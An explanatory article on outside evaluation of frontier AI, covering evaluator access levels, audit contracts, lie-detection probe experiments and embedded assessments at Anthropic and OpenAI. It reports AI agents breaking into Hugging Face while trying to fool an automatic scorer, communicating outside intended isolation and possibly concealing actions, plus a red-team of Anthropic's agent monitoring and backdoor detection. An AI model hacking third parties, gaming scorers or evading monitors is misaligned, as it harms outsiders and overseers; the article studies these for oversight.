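# Legal rights of access and enforceable consequences in AI evaluation

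## What an outside evaluation needs in order to matter

An outside evaluation of an AI system is a test or study by people who do not work for the company that built it. Evaluators may want to know what the system can do, what it tends to do when nobody steers it, or whether its safeguards hold. Much of this work now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies, the developers, build these models and decide when to release them. They also control access to most of what an evaluator would want to examine, namely the model's internal workings, the records of earlier tests, and the staff who ran them.

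Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. For outside evaluation to close that gap, evaluators need access and their findings need to have consequences.

### Who does the testing

Most testing starts inside the company. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, internal teams usually assess a model's capabilities first and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may take part at either stage, "where appropriate", to confirm the company's safety claims or build confidence in them.

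Some outside evaluators work by invitation. Apollo Research tests models for several AI companies, and METR, another independent evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. An academic or journalist without an invitation can open an account, question the model and publish the answers, but risks losing the account or drawing a legal threat. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also examined models before release.

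An evaluator can be outside a company without being independent of it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, classifies evaluators by their relation to what they evaluate. The first party provides it. The second party has a user's interest in it, as does a buyer or a regulator acting for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant whom the company hires and controls therefore does first-party work. People in AI policy use "third party" more loosely, for any person or body outside the developer other than the regulator, so a evaluator described this way may or may not be independent. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who controls which systems the evaluator may examine, what questions the evaluator may ask and how much of the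 findings is made public.

### One claim, four ways to check it

Bogen, who writes for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, complains that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

An evaluation measures something about the model. For example, an evaluator might give two groups the same planning exercise, one group with the model and the other with only the internet, and have experts grade the plans. RAND, a US research institute, published a study like this in 2023. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that plans made with a language model's help were no more viable than the others. That result applies to the models of 2023 and the people in that exercise. No finite number of tests could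 prove that a model cannot help people make more viable plans.

Inspection means examining something to decide whether it meets requirements. These may be detailed, or general enough that the inspector has to use professional judgement. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the example of fire extinguishers. If an AI developer has told customers that a filter blocks questions about dangerous pathogens in every version of its product, an inspector checks whether the filter is running in each one.

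An audit usually covers more than test results. The auditor gathers information and judges objectively how far the company or its product meets requirements set beforehand. These might come from the developer's own policy, such as a rule against releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. The auditor would ask for the test results, the minutes of the release decision, and an interview with the engineer who ran the tests. The auditor would also check whether the company tested the same version it sold. The audit ends with a finding that the company followed the rule, broke it, or followed it in part.

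An evaluation may end in certification, a third party's written statement that the product meets the requirements. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. A certificate for this model would cover the rule about novices and pathogens, but not the announcement that the model cannot help *anyone*.

### Four premises and their doubts

The argument for backing outside evaluation with law has four premises, all open to doubt. Together, they support giving evaluators a right of access, meaning a claim to see or test something that is enforceable by statute or contract, rather than permission that the company can withdraw. They also support enforceable consequences that the developer cannot waive, such as a fine or withdrawal from the market.

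An evaluation's findings are limited by what the evaluator could see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. They could send inputs and read outputs (black-box access) but could not study the model's weights, the numbers set by training, or the company's records. This matters for the biological claim because a tester who gets a refusal does not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter, which can fail, is blocking the answer. Customer access also doesn't let an evaluator test a model that the developer runs only in-house. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Even an evaluator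 who sees everything may see unrepresentative behaviour. The nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the questioner is. The effects were small on average but harder to spot in newer models.

Unless a law or contract says otherwise, the company under evaluation controls what the evaluator sees. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with its own experts in AI governance, that nearly licensed an AI platform under terms forbidding any "test or review" of it. A federal agency would have struggled to accept those terms for a high-stakes system, because US procurement guidance directs agencies to preserve their ability to test. Evaluators who are given access by developers mostly work under confidential, one-off contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope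 and publication of the work.

An institution can also take part in a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The paper also reports that, across a small sample of twelve African evaluation projects, teams with authority over the design but not over the computing power, data, funding and model access never got beyond partial independence. Still, the law school had its clause struck out in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that some customers can win access by bargaining, without a new law.

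An evaluation also needs a line between passing and failing. Suppose that novices working alone get 9 of 40 laboratory steps right, and novices with the model get 13. Whether the model is too dangerous to release depends on how much help somebody has decided is too much. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the requirements exist before an audit begins, and Bogen recommends that evaluators set the threshold of concern before they run the test. Otherwise the company can look at the score first and then decide that it is acceptable. A fixed criterion can also narrow the search, however, and Bogen points out that broad exploration without one can uncover harms that nobody had foreseen. Krywko reported that in September 2026 there was also no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

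The last premise is that a finding changes what a company does only if it has consequences for the company. Bogen observes that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessment rest on the assumption that it will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks it detects, but that ideas about what would make them do so differ dramatically. A report that a model gives novices real help with a pathogen might lead to a delayed release, a lost government contract, a fine or nothing. Brundage and colleagues want strong incentives to comply with safety standards, and they expect some of these to come from insurers, investors and public buyers who favour developers that pass. The British and American government institutes provide real evidence against the premise, since developers fixed safety issues that the institutes found in voluntary pre-release tests. A harder test of whether findings work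 without compulsion would be one that required a company to give up a launch.

### From the Seoul promises to the summer of 2026

On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

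The wording on outside evaluation is looser. The companies affirmed a commitment to current best practices, including red-teaming for severe and novel threats, where internal and external testers attack a model to find its faults. The text does not specify what access outside testers should get or whether they may publish. Companies should consider external results "as appropriate" when assessing risks, and each would explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in those assessments. The companies would set their own thresholds, with input from trusted actors such as their home governments. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them. A developer that brought in outside red-teamers could therefore still decide how much to show them.

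Governments meant to supply some of the missing criteria. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the end of the summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons. The companies had until the next summit, held in France in February 2025, to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes twelve published policies, of which xAI's was still a draft, and signatories that had published nothing. Brundage and colleagues found that by the end of 2025 participation in outside testing was still voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

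The US government kept to the same approach in early June 2026, when President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to give the government 30 days' access to models before release. The order expressly ruled out reading this as a mandatory licence. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, add that officials soon became more assertive, imposing temporary export controls on two Anthropic models and asking OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

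On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents it was testing in an internal evaluation. The agents were built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and had acted in unanticipated ways, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. According to Kahn and Forlini, the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test OpenAI was running. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena as writing that agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked third parties in separate incidents.

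The breach illustrates the problem of access, because no customer could have tested the unreleased model and the failure happened inside the developer's own testing. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover what companies do with models internally. Even the victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, had to ask OpenAI executives to release the details of the hack when he met them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

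An outside evaluator might not have prevented any of this. Jake Williams, a security researcher whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed, strongly suspected a control failure in the lab where OpenAI attacks its own models to find their faults. An evaluator with access could have looked for such a weakness but might have missed it.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for mandatory independent safety testing. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent audits, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). By mid-August, lawmakers in Congress and the states were proposing third-party auditors, Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*. Illinois already had a law on audits, and the European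 Union had given its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, powers to demand access.

Industry leaders also made proposals, on their own terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already suggested a standards body that companies would join voluntarily at first. Participation would become mandatory only once the body's assessments had proved reliable. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish, though the company could redact some material.

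CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the same month, covers an even wider range of proposals, from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve systems before release. CDT supports the general aim but warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

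## How much access different evaluations require

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. A journalist who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock needs only an account. An evaluator who wants to know whether the same model would help with a pathogen once someone had bypassed its safeguards needs a version without them, which the company doesn't sell. Using the chatbot won't show either of them the results of the company's own tests.

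People in the field usually classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators also need information about the model and enough time to use it.

### From a customer's account to the company's files

Evaluators with the least access can use only the public product. A harmful answer from it is strong evidence, since customers can get the same answer, but a refusal may come from a filter rather than the model itself. Limits on how many questions an account can send may also leave too few answers for reliable statistics. This testing can start only once the model is on sale.

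Before release, a developer can make black-box access far more useful than an account, even though the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues include snapshots of the model from different points in training, a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse, a switch for the filters, and the model's written-out reasoning. If the helpful-only version also gets the pathogen questions wrong, refusal training is probably not what held the model back, though the evaluator may have asked badly, and nobody can try every input. Untried inputs are an especially serious problem with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, such as an odd phrase. A tester who never types the phrase will never see the behaviour. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses.

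Grey-box access is partial access to a model. An evaluator may see the probability a language model gives every possible next word, as well as the word it produces. A model that picks the correct one of two laboratory steps may have given it a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and an evaluator who sees only the answers would have to ask many times to tell which. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples, as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that refusal training has hidden, so it gives a better estimate of the most a determined misuser could get from the model.

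White-box access gives the evaluator the full activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. It also gives the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change the result. An evaluator can use these to search for the changes that make a dangerous behaviour appear, or to look for internal signs of lying. Brundage and colleagues also include the weights and architecture in their definition of white-box access. But an evaluator can't tell from the weights whether the company tested the version it released, or what it did about a bad result.

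For those questions the evaluator needs access to data, documents and people, which Brundage and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Training data can show whether papers on dangerous pathogens got past the developer's filters. Internal reports can show whether the company published only its better results. This kind of access may not include the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that after the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. An embedded assessment, which gives outsiders employee-like access, can combine outside-the-box access with access to the model.

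Papers use the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, the prompts and the records of an agent's actions but none of the model's internals. If a contract promised grey-box access, one side could therefore take that to mean word probabilities and the other server logs, so it is safer for the contract to list the items to be provided.

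### What "appropriate" access could mean

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It doesn't define "appropriate", but it names three standards that could qualify: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

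| | Level 1: best practice | Level 2: state of the art | Level 3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries and answers, training snapshots, helpful-only version, written-out reasoning, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
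| Information | The model's standing instructions, topics in and out of the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests, details of its safeguards | Adds the methods behind the company's tests, and settings for tools and sampling | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

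Level 1 might suit a minor update, and level 2 might suit a model markedly more capable than its predecessor. Charnock and colleagues would reserve level 3 for cases such as a large jump in capability where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

This information changes how an evaluator should interpret a test result. If a model fails a pathogen test, its standing instructions may show that it was told to avoid the subject. At level 1, the company only has to state what its own tests found. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. At level 3, the evaluator could check such a statement by reading the transcripts.

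Even the lowest level requires more time than some evaluators have had. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests in three weeks or less. They also describe evaluators at level 1 as short of time, which is inconsistent with the level's guarantee of at least 20 business days, the period the Code treats as enough for most evaluations. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a different version from the one tested.

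Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 access clearly feasible, and companies have already provided parts of it. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters. Level 3 had no such precedent in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods are useful came from models whose weights anyone can download.

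Tying the levels to current practice also rewards companies for disclosing little. Level 2 includes no more information about training data than level 1 because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more, although Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage the risks of doing so. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that matching a level would not guarantee compliance. The levels also don't determine what access the Commission itself may demand.

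### Is black-box access enough?

The debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the main complaints about black-box access: testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs skews the result, and explanations based only on inputs and outputs may misidentify causes.

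In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access. They say that queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and give results that are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. The last claim holds only if the developer passes on the model's real answers and the model behaves the same way under test as in use. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more access.

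Goyal and colleagues cite some direct evidence from a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and others, in which auditors tried to find an objective hidden in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only API access, meaning it could only send queries to the model, did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result can't show which made the difference. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of deception detectors in which the white-box ones did only slightly better than the black-box ones.

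Cen returned to the question with Goyal and Ho in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, using examples with known answers. Then they varied the probes' access, data and compute. They varied access by giving the probes first the model's outputs, then the scores or probabilities behind them, and then the model's hidden layers one after another, starting near the output. They varied data by changing the number of queries or transcripts, and compute by changing the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three audit tasks.

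#### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Suppose a hiring model says yes to 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two rates:

gap = |0.60 − 0.45| = 0.15

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, on synthetic data, with a wide range of gaps. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these classifiers and used 253 new ones for the final test. The probes used 4 to 100 queries for each estimate and had 500 to 200,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

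More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

An auditor who checks two men and two women and subtracts one group's rate from the other's will typically be off by about 0.49, over three times the gap in the example. With fifty of each, the typical error falls to about 0.10. The gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can measure it from outputs alone, and the main problem is having too few of them.

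#### Catching a developer that swaps answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query about one person and returns the model's response for a different person. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar case on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They trained 1,500 classifiers for this task and gave the probes between 1 and 1,400 queries per model.

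The detection score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50, however much data or compute they had. On average across all amounts of data and compute, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. This brought the average to about 0.69, which includes probes with a single query per model that did little better than guessing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and bigger probes rarely helped.

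The auditor's success at this task depended on access because a yes looks the same whichever person it belongs to. The layer nearest the input plausibly still carries traces of the person's details, so a probe can detect that they don't match the query. The auditor needs less access when the developer cheats less carefully. When Goyal and colleagues let the developer simply pick the nearest case with the opposite answer, the model's scores for the substitutes were close to the decision threshold, and the auditor could identify nearly all of them from the raw score alone.

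These classifiers take five inputs and, going by their layer sizes, have 865 parameters, whereas *AI Integrity* puts frontier models at hundreds of billions or trillions. The largest probe in the fairness test was more than 200 times the size of the model under audit, an advantage no auditor of a frontier model will have. Using small models made it possible to train more than a thousand with known faults and see which resource helps. The study's reasoning applies to models of any size, because an auditor can't tell from a bare yes what produced it. The numerical results may not carry over, because a language model's reply contains much more information than a yes or no and might let an auditor detect a swap without access to the model's internals.

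#### Telling a lie from an honest reply

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model received an instruction to be truthful or to deceive, and then a user asked it whether a simple statement was true. When instructed to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instruction.

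With the largest probes, the average detection scores across the four models were as follows.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from a single layer near the output. Compute mattered little, since with 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

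Suppose a company offers an auditor either 100 transcripts with one hidden layer or 3,000 transcripts with only the text and word probabilities. On average the layer scores slightly higher, 0.92 to 0.90, so thirty times the data doesn't quite replace it. But the results differ greatly between models. The layer scores higher on Qwen (0.98 to 0.88) and Llama (0.94 to 0.92), the two options tie on Gemma at 0.93, and the extra transcripts score higher on Mistral (0.88 to 0.85). If the company also withholds the word probabilities, the layer is the better choice on all four. An auditor who didn't know which of these models a new one resembled would do better to ask for the layer.

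That advice holds only for lies like those the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on such lies and 0.67 on new kinds. One new kind is close to what evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry about. A user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question on biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. With only the text and word probabilities, they scored 0.57 and 0.56. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail caused the probes to fit too closely to the lies in their training data.

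These experiments qualify the claim that black-box access is insufficient. It can be nearly sufficient for a fairness audit with enough queries, but it was useless for catching swapped yes-or-no answers. It detected lies fairly well on some models, and access to one hidden layer made up most of the shortfall. The experiments did not test access to weights or training data, or attacks that alter the model, so they don't address Casper and colleagues' argument about backdoors. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such substitutions, because some backdoors would not be easy to find even for an evaluator who had the full training data but could only send queries.

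### Trade secrets, theft and personal data

A company that opens its model to outsiders takes risks. Hurel and colleagues studied these risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, in a project supported by Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. They report that companies mainly fear intellectual property leaks, reverse engineering and tampering with the model.

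Theft of the weights is the most serious of these, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the model itself, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most of the other cases that Hurel and colleagues collected don't involve evaluators. In one, OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using large numbers of automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and call their risk ratings indicative.

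Those ratings don't rise steadily from black-box to white-box access. Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary querying as a high risk for bypassing safeguards and a medium risk for theft. They rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and the ability to change them as the most dangerous access overall. But their category of reading internals covers both activations and weights, and a developer can share some activations without sharing the weights. It can run an evaluator's queries on its own servers and send back the activations of one layer. In the lie-detection experiment, one layer worked nearly as well as six. Sharing activations still carries some risk, as Charnock and colleagues warn that even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

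For evaluators who need to work with the weights, Hurel and colleagues propose secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where evaluators can run tests on the model without the weights leaving. They also propose session logs, security screening of staff, passwords that expire automatically and contracts that require evaluators to destroy the data afterwards. If Meta had kept LLaMA on its own servers, researchers could have queried it without receiving a file they could leak. But enclaves require all parties to be online at once, and setting up the safeguards takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues also expect that privacy-preserving tools will need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

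Personal data gets little attention in the RUSI paper, though Goyal and colleagues list it among the reasons companies resist access. Evaluators can answer many questions without reading anything personal. For example, a count is enough to show how much pathogen research got past a filter. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the data they need and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Neither measure helps much in finding out whether a chatbot encouraged a particular user to harm himself. Somebody then has to read the conversation, and the way to protect privacy is to remove names and limit who sees it.

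Trade secrets are harder to protect, since evaluators can't return what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues would let evaluators see only what their task requires and bind them with non-compete clauses. They also want developers to check evaluators' queries for patterns that suggest copying, but this would also show developers which weaknesses honest evaluators were looking for. A body independent of developers and evaluators could review the query logs instead.

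## Access granted by agreement with the developer

An evaluator who needs more than a customer's account usually has to sign a contract with the developer. The leading developers reserve the right to decide when to work with outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's policy of doing so "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies of doing so "as appropriate". A contract gives the evaluator a right of access only if it binds the developer to provide particular things for an agreed time.

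### What goes into the contract

Either side can propose an evaluation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse what its agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR helped shape the request. On 28 July it published an outline of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require. METR and OpenAI reached an agreement the next day.

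The contract sets which questions and systems the evaluators may investigate, often which dates they may look into, and how long they have. A fixed period lets both sides plan, but the work stops on the last day even if the evaluators are still following a lead. Confidentiality terms may require them to sign non-disclosure agreements, use the company's laptops and take no copies off the premises.

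Before publication, the developer normally reads a draft, points out factual errors and asks the evaluator to remove sensitive material. Contracts differ in how far the developer can enforce such requests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in-house. All four companies shared non-public information for it, and METR did not need their approval to publish. But when METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause, which lets a developer block the findings as long as the public learns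 that an evaluation took place, and when and why it did.

An evaluator has few good options if the developer stops cooperating. It can sue for breach if the contract promised the missing access, but a lawsuit would probably outlast the evaluation, and the developer would be unlikely to invite the evaluator back. It can also withdraw or, if its terms allow, publish the findings it has and state what it was unable to examine.

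### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring system

Anthropic's staff use AI agents in their work, and the company monitors those agents for harmful behaviour. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of this monitoring to find out what it would miss. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

The pilot uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR identifying it. An evaluator who could only query the model could hardly have found either, because the faults were in the systems around the model.

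The pilot was small. It involved one evaluator, covered part of the monitoring, and had only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR's public report doesn't describe a formal procedure for escalating a serious problem if Anthropic had declined to fix it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, so the pilot gives no evidence of how a disagreement would have ended.

### Six days at OpenAI

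The investigation at OpenAI began on 29 July 2026, eight days after the company disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an unusually full account of their terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under a contract with METR. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

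1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or intend them for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their misbehaviour?

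OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out three topics from METR's outline: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The study period ended on 13 July, although OpenAI says the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after that. A regulator could therefore learn from the report how the attack unfolded, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses behind it.

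The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model under different conditions to see what triggered the behaviour. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data and had to request datasets instead. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

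OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there instead of the planned two. On the last visit it gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To check for gaps, they took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

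This access changed the account of the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn and Forlini had written that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. The transcripts suggested instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly and were looking for a way to fool it.

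Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents made errors and accepted the attackers' account too readily, and they say they can't rule out that the agents lied. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000.

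OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' written-out reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

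### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic was much longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with total hours equal to those of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI, since faster development leaves less time to build and test safeguards.

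METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an index of model capabilities, on which Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

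METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

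Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than commercial secrecy alone, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

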